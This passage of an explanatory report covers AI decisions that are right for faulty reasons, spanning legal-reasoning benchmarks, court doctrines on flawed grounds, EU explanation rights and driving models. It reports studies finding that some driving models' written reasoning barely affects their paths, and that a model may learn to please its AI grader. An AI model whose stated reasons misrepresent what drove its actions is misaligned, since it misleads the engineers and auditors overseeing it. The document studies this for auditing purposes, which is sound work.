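- whether the conclusion follows from the law and facts

An automatic grader gave average scores of 66.9, 79.3 and 72.6 out of 100 across 28 models and settings. Lawyers also gave lower marks for the choice of law than for the argument, so a model can build a fairly coherent argument on law that does not fit the issue. Models that did well on the exam questions tended to do well on the real cases, with a correlation of 0.82.

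The scores for reasoning are less certain than the scores for exam answers. Scores from the automatic grader, which was based on GPT-5.5, had a correlation of 0.91 with human reviewers' scores on the exam questions, but only 0.31 on the real cases. On those cases, the grader ranked GPT-5.5 at the high reasoning setting first, with 92.8 points, while two lawyers ranked it ninth, with 77.9. The grader may favor its own style, but the lawyers marked only ten answers per model, so their ranking is also rough.

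The strictness of the marking also had a large effect on scores. On the same 200 answers, the automatic grader gave an average of 76.8 with a simple checklist, 56.3 with strict rules and 71.3 with the final version. One lawyer gave an average of 75.5. Han and colleagues had adjusted the rules partly by comparing the grader's scores with the lawyer's, so the similarity of the final averages is not independent evidence that the grader is right.

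*LegalScope* cannot show how often a correct result has a faulty basis, because in the real cases the prompt assigns the model a side to argue, so there is no result to get right. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), law-faculty experts graded each answer as a whole, so one mark covers everything from spotting the issues to clear writing. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, has separate points for the result, the legal bases and legal knowledge. Its marking scheme also mentions a result that differs from the reference solution but is correctly reasoned. Lawyers can reasonably reach different conclusions in some cases, so a mismatch with the reference answer is not always an error.

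Graders can even disagree about whether the result was right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used a marking scheme for Thai bar-exam essays that covers both the final answer and the quality of the reasoning. One answer, to a question about which party a company could claim against under partnership law, covered part of the rule on liability to outsiders but did not distinguish it from a rule that applies between the partners. Two human graders classed the final answer as incorrect, with good reasoning. Three AI graders judged the conclusion close enough to the reference and classed it as correct. This was the only one of 15 jointly graded answers that split the two groups this way, but a study that counted right results with bad reasons would have had to decide whether to include it.

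There is still no reliable estimate of how often current models reach a correct legal result through unsound reasoning. The Polish examination provides one documented case, from an outdated model. A useful estimate would need many cases with settled answers and blind grading by lawyers.

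## When a right result on a bad ground can stand in law

Courts have long had to decide whether a legal decision with the right result but the wrong reasons should stand. Their answer depends largely on whether the law left the decision-maker a choice, and on whose choice it was.

### Courts and agencies

The classic American case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was considering plans to reorganize a holding company for water and other utilities. Meanwhile, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares. The SEC approved a plan under which the managers had to give up these shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other holders received stock in the new company. The SEC found no dishonesty, but reasoned that judges had long forbidden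 people in positions of trust to make such purchases.

The Court held that judges had never laid down such a rule. The SEC argued that its order should stand anyway, because managers have too much control over the timing of a reorganization. The Court accepted that the SEC might have been able to justify the order on some such ground. But the SEC had not made the order for that reason, so the order could not stand.

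An appeals court must uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". The appeals court can supply the right legal ground itself, so returning the case would only make the lower court repeat its decision. This rule doesn't apply if the result depends on a fact that only a jury may decide and no jury has decided it.

Congress had given the policy choice in *Chenery* to the SEC, so a court that supplied a new reason would have made that choice for the agency. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in the Court's opinion that "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment". In a letter to the Chief Justice nine days before the ruling, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that a general SEC rule on the matter would have created "a totally different situation".

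The SEC reconsidered, gave new reasons and reached the same result. A lower court set this order aside too, but the US Supreme Court reversed that court in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947), so the managers lost after a four-year delay. Sending a case back at least makes the agency take responsibility for a reason it can defend. But the agency already knows which result it has announced, as Judge Neals did when he replaced his CorMedix opinion.

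The rule for lower courts would have applied to the first CorMedix opinion, which contained invented quotations. Whether a complaint is strong enough to proceed is a question of law, so an appeals court could have decided it afresh and upheld the result.

### Errors that made no difference

Courts also disregard *harmless errors*, meaning mistakes that did not affect the result. To test for this, a court can ask whether the decision-maker would have reached the same result without the mistake, or whether the mistake influenced the decision actually made. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a criminal case, the Supreme Court asked the second question. It held that a conviction could not stand if the error had substantially influenced the jury, even if there was enough untainted evidence to support the verdict.

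The two tests give different results when a decision is right for faulty reasons. For example, the benefits tool might refuse an applicant because of her postcode when her income is also too high for her to qualify. The postcode decides the claim, but a proper assessment would also have ended in refusal.

The US Supreme Court gives courts little room to guess what a federal agency would have found in a proper assessment. In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), a banking regulator had barred a Michigan bank executive from the industry. An appeals court found legal errors in the regulator's reasoning but upheld the sanction because the evidence supported it. The Supreme Court reversed. A court need not send a case back to the agency if the law required the agency's decision, but this regulator had a choice of sanctions.

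It also matters who has to prove that an error was harmful. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the Court held that people claiming veterans' benefits normally had to show that the agency's mistake had harmed them. That would be difficult for an applicant who cannot inspect the software behind a refusal.

### "Highly likely" in England

English courts can let a flawed decision stand if the flaw probably made no difference to the result. Judges used to refuse a remedy on this ground only if the result would inevitably have been the same. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant "would not have been substantially different". The court may disregard this rule for reasons of exceptional public interest. According to the official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act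 2015* (2015), which introduced the rule, it also applies to requests for permission to bring a case.

The statute does not give a percentage for "highly likely". If it meant 90%, and 100 people each had a 90% chance of losing under a proper process, about 10 of them would have won. The rule would deny all 100 a remedy, including those 10, to avoid repeating decisions that would mostly come out the same.

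Judges applying this rule also risk making the official's choice themselves. In a 2020 case about a third runway at Heathrow, the Court of Appeal warned courts not to stray into the merits of the decision.

In a recent immigration case, Ms. Hippolyte had applied for indefinite leave to remain in the UK. *Substantially Different?* (2026), on the UK Human Rights Blog, recounts that the first judge found the Home Secretary had failed to consider using a discretion to grant it even though she did not meet the criteria. The judge refused a remedy because he thought it highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same. The Court of Appeal overturned that refusal in 2025. According to Jackson, in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, this was the first time an appeal court had reversed a refusal of relief under that section.

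The American and English rules would probably treat the postcode refusal as follows, if the postcode was irrelevant but not itself a forbidden ground.

| The applicant's income is over the limit, and... | US review of an agency | English judicial review |
|---|---|---|
| the law requires refusal | The refusal can stand | The court refuses a remedy, barring exceptional public interest |
| officials may waive the limit for hardship, but nobody considered it | The claim goes back to the agency | The result depends on whether officials would very probably have refused a waiver |

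### Forbidden grounds

Some grounds are so objectionable that courts do not ask whether they affected the outcome. In *Vasquez v. Hillery* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld an order setting aside a murder conviction because officials had kept Black people off the grand jury that charged the defendant in 1962. A trial jury later found him guilty, but the Court declined to treat the discrimination as harmless.

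Under US employment law, a decision can be unlawful because of its motive and still stand. An employer breaks the law if race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if it also had other motives. But if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the worker cannot get damages or their job back. A court can still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop, and award legal fees.

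This is a useful model for a tool that refuses every foreign national, where all those who apply happen to be over the income limit. The applicants may have no right to the benefit, but they have a valid complaint about being refused for their nationality, and the office needs to end the practice.

### Verdicts based on group statistics

A postcode refusal is open to another objection even where no law forbids using postcodes, because the refusal depends on how often other people's claims failed. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus she could not identify had forced her off course at night. Only one company had a license to run a bus route on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the "mathematical chances" might favor her case somewhat, but that this was not enough.

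Many philosophers agree that such a verdict would be defective even if it happened to be true. In the hypothetical bus crash that Vandenburgh discusses, one company runs 80% of the buses in town. That figure would be the same whichever company's bus had caused the crash. But an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time would probably have named the other company if its bus had been responsible. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) call this property of her testimony *sensitivity*. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) looked instead for a causal connection. The crash caused the witness's report but not the company's share of the buses.

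By either standard, a postcode is poor evidence of income. The applicant would have the same postcode even if she earned £15,000. A counterfactual test that varies her income checks whether the tool's decision depends on the fact that should control it.

The main reply is that courts make more mistakes when they refuse statistical evidence. Suppose 100 victims of unidentified buses sue the larger company, with no evidence except its 80% share of the buses. A court that always finds the company liable is right 80 times, while a court that always dismisses the claim is right only 20 times and rules against 80 victims whom the company did injure. Frederick Schauer (2003) adds that all evidence relies on generalizations. For example, we believe eyewitnesses partly because people in their position are usually right.

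Enoch and colleagues do not think that courts should give up accuracy just to have verdicts that count as knowledge. They defend the courts' reluctance mainly on the basis of incentives, since people have less reason to obey the law if the verdict will not depend on what they did. Under the 80% rule, the smaller bus company would never pay for a crash in which the bus was unidentified.

Courts have sometimes compromised. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which manufacturer had made it, so California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

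The accuracy argument is strongest when, as in that case, nothing better than the statistics is available. A welfare office that has the applicant's income on file can't rely on that argument, because comparing the income with the limit would be more accurate as well as fairer.

### The reason on the record

An American court reviewing an agency's decision looks at the grounds in the record. If a letter refusing benefits gives the applicant's income as the reason, the court will normally review that reason, even if the software used her postcode. Courts occasionally examine whether the stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested it was contrived. The challengers had internal documents, which a benefits applicant is unlikely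 to have.

If a caseworker compares the income with the limit before signing, the decision may have a sound basis even though the tool's advice did not. If she signs without checking, the office's decision rests on the tool's faulty basis.

### What EU law lets people find out

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good.

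The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by the German website datenschutz notizen. IDPC, Malta's data-protection authority, notes that she must be able to tell which of her personal data the system used. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

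The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to giving the person the results of a counterfactual test. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. A company may object that the details are a trade secret, but CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that secrecy does not prevent disclosure to a data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

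This right is meant for decisions that software makes alone. In an earlier case, decided in 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can count as such a decision if the organization receiving it draws strongly on it. The right may therefore not cover a refusal if a caseworker considers the tool's advice but genuinely decides for herself.

The EU's AI Act has a further right, to an explanation, that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Under Article 86 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), a person affected by a decision can ask the organization that made it to explain the role of a high-risk AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken". The organization must have relied on the system's output, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental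 rights. The system must also be listed in the act's Annex III, which includes access to essential services and the administration of justice (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the general start date of the AI Act. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027, but did not postpone Article 86. In its guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman takes the view that provisions not postponed apply from the August date. An organization could still argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody can use the Article 86 right before December 2027.

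Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the classification rules take effect, the amended act's rules apply to organizations using it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. If this exemption includes Article 86, a welfare office using old software may not have to give anyone an explanation under that article until then.

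The GDPR right comes closer to the operative basis than the other right does. The words "actually applied" mean that a company can't satisfy it with a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. But the applicant still receives the company's own account and can't run the system to check it. An authority or court with access to the system's details is better able to check that account.

Article 86 gives only a right to an explanation. Its wording does not mention the procedure actually applied, and an office that bought its software may not know what the software relied on.

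### A test for auditors

For each correct decision with a faulty basis, an auditor can take over two questions from these rules:

1. Would a sound process have had to reach the same result?
2. Was the ground itself forbidden?

To decide whether the result had to be the same, the auditor sets the faulty ground aside and applies the proper rule to the established facts. If the rule allows only one result, the decision can stand. If it leaves room for judgment, someone with the authority to decide should consider the case again, preferably without knowing the first result. This test is deliberately stricter than the English "highly likely" standard, because an auditor who guesses how an official would have used their discretion is making the official's choice for them.

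If the answer to the second question is yes, the auditor should report a wrong even if the decision stands. The applicable law determines what the person can claim for that wrong.

A court usually has to settle one case, whereas an auditor also has to consider future cases. If the law required 95 of 100 refusals that were based on postcode, those 95 may stand, but all 100 count toward the faulty share and the office still shouldn't use the tool on new claims. Similarly, the car that braked for a shadow had to stop anyway because of the pedestrian. No law forbids braking for shadows, but the engineers still have to fix the software that missed the pedestrian.

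## Driving models whose stated reasons do not steer the car

Some newer driving models, called *driving vision-language-action models*, take camera images, write their reasoning in words and then output a path for the car. Several research groups have tested whether the words affect the path, and they usually found little effect. If a model writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and the car stops, the pedestrian may not be the reason. Engineers who want to fix a car that brakes for shadows therefore may not be able to learn why it braked from what the model wrote.

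### From camera images to a path

A typical model works like this:

1. It receives images from several cameras, covering the last second or two.
2. It receives the car's speed, its recent positions and often a navigation instruction, such as to turn left.
3. It writes its reasoning, which can be one sentence or a long description of the scene.
4. It outputs a path, which is a list of points for the car to reach, such as one for each half second of the next three seconds.

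The model writes its reasoning based on the images, motion data and instruction, then produces the car's path from both that reasoning and the same inputs. It can therefore work out the path directly from the inputs, without using its reasoning.

Driving models differ in how their written reasoning is connected to the path they plan. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models at KAIST, a South Korean university. AutoVLA writes the path as a continuation of its reasoning. In two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, a separate network draws the path, guided by the model that wrote the reasoning. ORION's planner receives an internal summary instead of the text. The researchers left out another model, OmniDrive, because its planner does not receive the reasoning,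 so the reasoning cannot affect the path.

### Why continuing the recent motion scores well

Developers usually score a path by its distance from the one a human driver took in the same recorded scene. If the model's path has points *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and the human's has points *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, then

average displacement error = (|*w*₁ − *h*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ − *h*ₙ|) / *n*.

Suppose a car is traveling at 10 meters per second, and a model always predicts that it will keep the same speed and direction. On a clear road the human driver does nearly the same, and the error is perhaps 0.3 meters. In another scene, a pedestrian steps out and the human brakes at 5 m/s², stopping after 10 meters. The model's predicted path continues through the pedestrian and covers 30 meters in three seconds. Averaged over points half a second apart, the error for this scene is about 9 meters. But if one scene in 100 is like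 this, the model's average error rises only from 0.30 to 0.39 meters.

A recorded scene can also reveal how the human driver reacted. The recorded speeds are the driver's, and the driver may already have started to brake for the pedestrian. A model can then continue the braking without having detected anyone, but it won't have this cue on the road, where no human has braked first. Similarly, a model that predicts court rulings can pick up hints of the result from the judge's wording.

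Researchers noticed the problem in 2023 using nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), from Baidu, describes a simple planner that received the car's past motion but no images. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners with cameras, although those planners did better on collisions. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that models given the car's own speed relied mainly on it in these fairly simple scenes and made too little use of the camera images.

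### Training without images or reasoning

Those planners did not write reasons. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) asked whether written reasoning would make a difference. They built about 50,000 training samples from recordings of human driving in 61 kinds of situation. Each sample contained images, text describing the car's motion and route, an explanation, and the path the human took. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations after receiving the human's path, so models trained on these samples learned to write justifications for decisions the driver had already made.

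The researchers then trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model with different parts left out. They tested each version on 200 sampled scenes from each of 14 scene types. They scored how well its path matched the human's and how it performed in a simulator where other road users follow their recorded movements. The table gives results three seconds ahead.

| What the model worked with | Score against human path | Simulator score | Average path error | Collisions |
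|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Everything except past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

The version without images or reasoning slightly beat the full version on both scores. It had a few more collisions, but fewer (2.09% compared with 3.05%) when Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different base model. This version could not see a red light or a pedestrian, so the test must rarely have required a model to use images of the road.

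The full version might still have used its images and reasoning, so Song and colleagues also altered each after training. When they replaced the images with a contradictory scene, the model scored 92.36 and 92.27. When they replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, it scored 92.39 and 92.17. All four scores are within about 0.2 points of the originals. Some individual paths may have changed without affecting the averages.

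False motion data had a much larger effect. The researchers tested a version of the model that had extra training to reward accurate paths. They added a false sideways speed, equal to 10% of the car's forward speed, to its input. Across 300 scenes, this moved the end of the path by an average of 5.89 meters, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a merge from the left looked like one from the right. In every sample they inspected, the model's stated reasoning correctly supported one direction, but its path went in the other.

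The steep drop in the last row of the table is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. Any driver needs to know the car's speed, and the path error is measured in meters. A model that misestimates speed from images by 1 m/s will misplace the car by 3 meters after three seconds, even if it gets everything else in the scene right. The models did just as well without images, which is better evidence of a shortcut.

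### Editing the reasons

Song and colleagues trained their own models, whereas Manalu and colleagues tested models that other groups had released. They also measured how far the path moved, which can reveal changes that an average score hides. For each scene, they had the model write its reasoning, edited the text, put it back and had the model draw a new path from the same images and motion data. They used five edits:

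- **Deletion** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- **Negation** uses a template to reverse the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the way is clear.
- **Rewriting** has a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- **Swapping** inserts the decision from another scene.

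A model may react to any new wording, even if the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For an edit *T* in scene *s*, the paired effect is

Δ_*T*(*s*) = *d*_*T*(*s*) − *d*_paraphrase(*s*),

where *d* is the average distance between the new path and the path from the model's own unedited reasoning. If negation moves the path by 0.9 meters and a paraphrase moves it by 0.6, the paired effect is 0.3 meters.

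To compare models, Manalu and colleagues divided the average effect by how far that model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. An effect of 0.3 meters is 10% if blanking the cameras moves the path 3 meters. The table gives rounded percentages for two sets of recorded scenes, DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349).

| Model and scenes | Deletion | Filler | Swapping | Negation | Rewriting | Shift with blank cameras |
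|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with the wrong decision. For ORION, a rewritten decision made no more difference than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewriting but hardly at all to swapping or negation.

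Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, which moved the end of its path by 1.6 to 2.1 meters on average. Yet deleting its reasoning had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The model could apparently draw much the same path without reasons, but false reasons could change that path. The two Alpamayo models have the same design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 received reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. That training may have strengthened the link between its reasoning and its path.

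A model can follow the words and still score a small percentage. If an edit changes a half-meter nudge to the left into a half-meter nudge to the right, a model that obeys it perfectly moves the end of its path by only one meter. Blanking the cameras moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 9.26 meters, so obeying the edit perfectly would score about 11%. Comparing edits is more informative. AutoVLA and ORION usually reacted less to text with the opposite meaning than to no text.

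In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried a similar experiment on a single scene, in which the car was accelerating straight through a green light. They gave each model five false lines of reasoning. One said that a pedestrian was approaching the crosswalk, another that the light had turned red and the car should brake at once. The others called for accelerating, turning left or turning right. Two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, drew nearly identical paths for all five when they had the images. Without the images, OpenREAD's paths began to differ, but Alpamayo-1.5's did not.

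This conflicts with the KAIST result for Alpamayo-1.5. The KAIST figures come from 349 scenes and include a control for wording, so they are better evidence of the model's usual behavior. Alpamayo-1.5 may have ignored the words in that one scene. Or the inserted text may not have reached the network that draws the path, which would explain why it had no effect even without images or motion data.

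### Erasing what the reasons mention

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images instead of the text. They took an object that a model had named as relevant to its decision, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera view along with its shadow and reflections. The model then wrote new reasoning and drew a new path. The researchers did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA, but not with ORION.

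The new reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, so it depended on what the cameras showed. But the new path did not always match the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side. With the object gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same. The study gives no figure for how often this happened.

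The researchers counted how often the unedited reasoning and path agreed on direction. In scenes where the reasoning gave a move to the left or right, they checked which side the path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
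| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The measure may be part of the reason, because a car that nudges left in a lane that curves right can still end up on the right. This matters more for small nudges, like the Alpamayo examples in the study, than for a turn at an intersection.

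AutoVLA's stated reasons usually matched the direction it drove, but altering them hardly changed its path. The most likely explanation is that both depend on the same inputs. AutoVLA receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left can produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left. People could use such a sentence to predict what the car will do, but not to find out why.

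### What ignored reasons reveal about safety

If a model's stated reasoning does not steer the car, the explanation is unreliable, but this does not by itself show that whatever does steer the car is unsafe. Suppose a model's images show a pedestrian in the road, and a researcher changes its reasoning to say that the way is clear. The car should still brake, because following the changed reasoning would mean hitting the pedestrian. Mistakes in the stated reasoning become more dangerous as the car's path follows that reasoning more closely.

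To find out whether the basis is safe, an auditor has to change the road scene and keep the car's motion the same.

| Change | Expected result | If the result does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the decision in the text | The path changes, if the text is the real reason | The explanation is unreliable |
| Erase the pedestrian from the images | The car no longer slows, if nothing else requires it | Something other than the pedestrian made it slow |
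| Add a pedestrian in the car's way | The car slows | The car is dangerous in this scene |

By this standard, the agents that Song and colleagues trained chose their paths on a faulty basis. Their scores hardly changed when the images showed a contradictory scene, so they must have relied mostly on the motion and route data. The evidence is less clear for the four models in the KAIST study. Blanking the cameras moved their paths by 2.4 to 3.3 meters on average, so the images had some effect, but the paths may have changed only because a blank image is a strange input.

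Chembu and colleagues also told the models in words that the scene had changed, for example that a light had turned red, and asked for a new path. ORION's new path was essentially the same as its old one in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive's in 89.0% and SimLingo's in 80.4%. This shows that the models did not act on the description, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a real red light, because the images they received still showed the original scene.

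The same benchmark includes 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if they changed. Across 13 models, the share of correct answers had almost no correlation with the path error (−0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. But UniDrive-VLA, which had the smallest path error at 0.68 meters, ranked seventh on the questions, so a developer who chose the model with the smallest error would not have gotten the one with the best answers.

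An unreliable explanation can still do harm. If a car was only continuing to brake, an engineer who reads that it slowed for a pedestrian may conclude that its pedestrian detection works.

### Training the reasons and the path together

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a driving model for accurate paths, which provides little incentive for better explanations. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared versions of Alpamayo before and after such training on 200 scenes. The paths often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

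They then trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to judge whether a driving model's output was consistent. It checks five things:

- whether the scene description matches the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path fits the justification

A driving model was trained with Pinocchio's judgments as part of its reward, then compared with models trained in other ways. The training scenes were from the United States, while the figures come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

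| Training | Average path error | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward that includes Pinocchio's judgments | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with training on path accuracy, Pinocchio improved consistency by 18 percentage points but increased path error by about 4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro both labeled the examples Pinocchio learned from and graded the final results. In a sample of 100, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators 87 to 95% of the time, so its grades are reasonable evidence, but the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini grades highly.

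A model's stated reasoning can also become more consistent with its path without having any more influence on it, because the model can learn to describe the path it was going to take anyway. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks without using its stated reasoning to calculate the path. Editing the reasoning and checking whether the path changes, as the KAIST study did, would help to show whether the path depends on the reasoning.

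The researchers also tested how models respond to hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists by painting them into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of the scenes, compared with 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. Its reasoning and path both responded, and were consistent with each other, in 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers call this second difference a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is about five scenes compared with three. The low totals are more informative, since every model failed to respond properly to most of the hazards. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images like these, so they might do better with real ones.

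Training a driving model to make its stated reasoning agree with its path may make it worse at answering questions. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy on their questions was 33.7 percentage points lower than that of the general-purpose model they compared it with, while OpenREAD's was only 2.3 points lower than its own counterpart's. Alpamayo's training had rewarded agreement between reasoning and path, while OpenREAD's had rewarded correct answers separately from the path. The researchers suspect that Alpamayo's reward discouraged reasoning that did not fit ordinary driving. They did not retrain any model to test this, and only three of the models they compared had received this kind of training.

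### Cross-examining a single decision

After a crash, an investigator needs to explain one decision. Before driving models wrote reasons, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, developed a way to question the software directly. Their tool, soid, translates the program's possible behavior into logical formulas. The investigator starts from the log of the event, changes some of the facts and asks either of two questions:

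- Would the car have moved in every one of these situations?
- Might the car have stayed still in at least one of them?

A program called a solver then either proves that the answer holds for the whole range of situations or gives an example where it doesn't.

The researchers demonstrated this on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way saw another car signaling a right turn and entered the intersection. The other car went straight, and the two collided. The researchers trained three versions of the first car. The "standard" version lost points for crashes and gained them for speed, the "impatient" version gained points only for speed, and the "pathological" version gained points for causing crashes. All three drove into the intersection, so an observer could not tell them apart from the event alone.

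The investigator first varied the other car's turn signal. The impatient and pathological cars would have moved whatever the signal, but the standard car might have waited. The investigator then varied the other car's position as well. The impatient car would still always have moved, but the pathological car might have waited, so the two questions distinguished all three cars.

An ordinary counterfactual test checks one changed case at a time, while a proof covers every case in the chosen range. But the proof method needs the program's code and accurate logs, and it assumes that the program always gives the same output for the same input. It also gets much slower as the range grows. Even for these small programs, questions about three possible signals took about 8 seconds, and adding a range of positions raised this to between 2.3 and 4.7 minutes. None of these studies applied the method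 to a model with billions of parameters. For such a model, an investigator can ask the same questions by running many edited scenes, but the answers will be estimates.

### Research models and cars on the road

The experiments on driving vision-language-action models used recorded or simulated scenes, and none tested a car on the road. Their percentages therefore do not estimate how often a car now in service would give a wrong explanation for its driving.

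A production system might work differently, partly because writing out reasoning takes time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, reports that one model took 6.58 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning and 4.46 seconds with a compressed form. A car at 10 m/s covers about 66 meters in 6.58 seconds. Some developers therefore use written reasoning during training but have the finished model act without it, and others have the model write reasons only in uncertain or risky situations.

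An investigator has no stated reasoning to check if a car acts without writing anything. If separate software writes an explanation afterward, editing it cannot change the car's path. Tang and colleagues consider such after-the-fact rationalization the main risk of models that describe a scene in words, because the text can look like reasoning even if a separate planner chose the action.

A manufacturer can find out which of these descriptions fits its own cars because it has access to the model and can edit the text, images and motion data separately. An outside investigator who has only the log should check any written reason against the camera images and the car's movements.

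## Running an audit on correct decisions

An ordinary accuracy test is finished with a decision once it matches the reference answer. An audit for faulty reasons starts with those matches:

1. Mark every decision from a chosen period as right or wrong.
2. Draw a random sample of the right ones, and add extra cases with high stakes or unusual facts.
3. Mix in some wrong decisions, and hide from the reviewers which ones were right and what happened afterward.
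4. Have the reviewers judge the basis of each decision, and rerun the case with changes that would expose a suspected shortcut.
5. Correct the count for the reviewers' own mistakes.
6. Grade each faulty basis by the harm it could do.
7. Decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw the system.

Hiding the results protects against outcome bias. The reruns are necessary because a tool's decision can rest on a faulty reason even when its stated explanation is sound.

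### Choosing the sample

A random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If one in 1,000 correct decisions was made for a dangerous reason, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The auditor therefore takes extra cases from groups where a fault would do the most harm, or where a shortcut and the proper rule are most likely to disagree.

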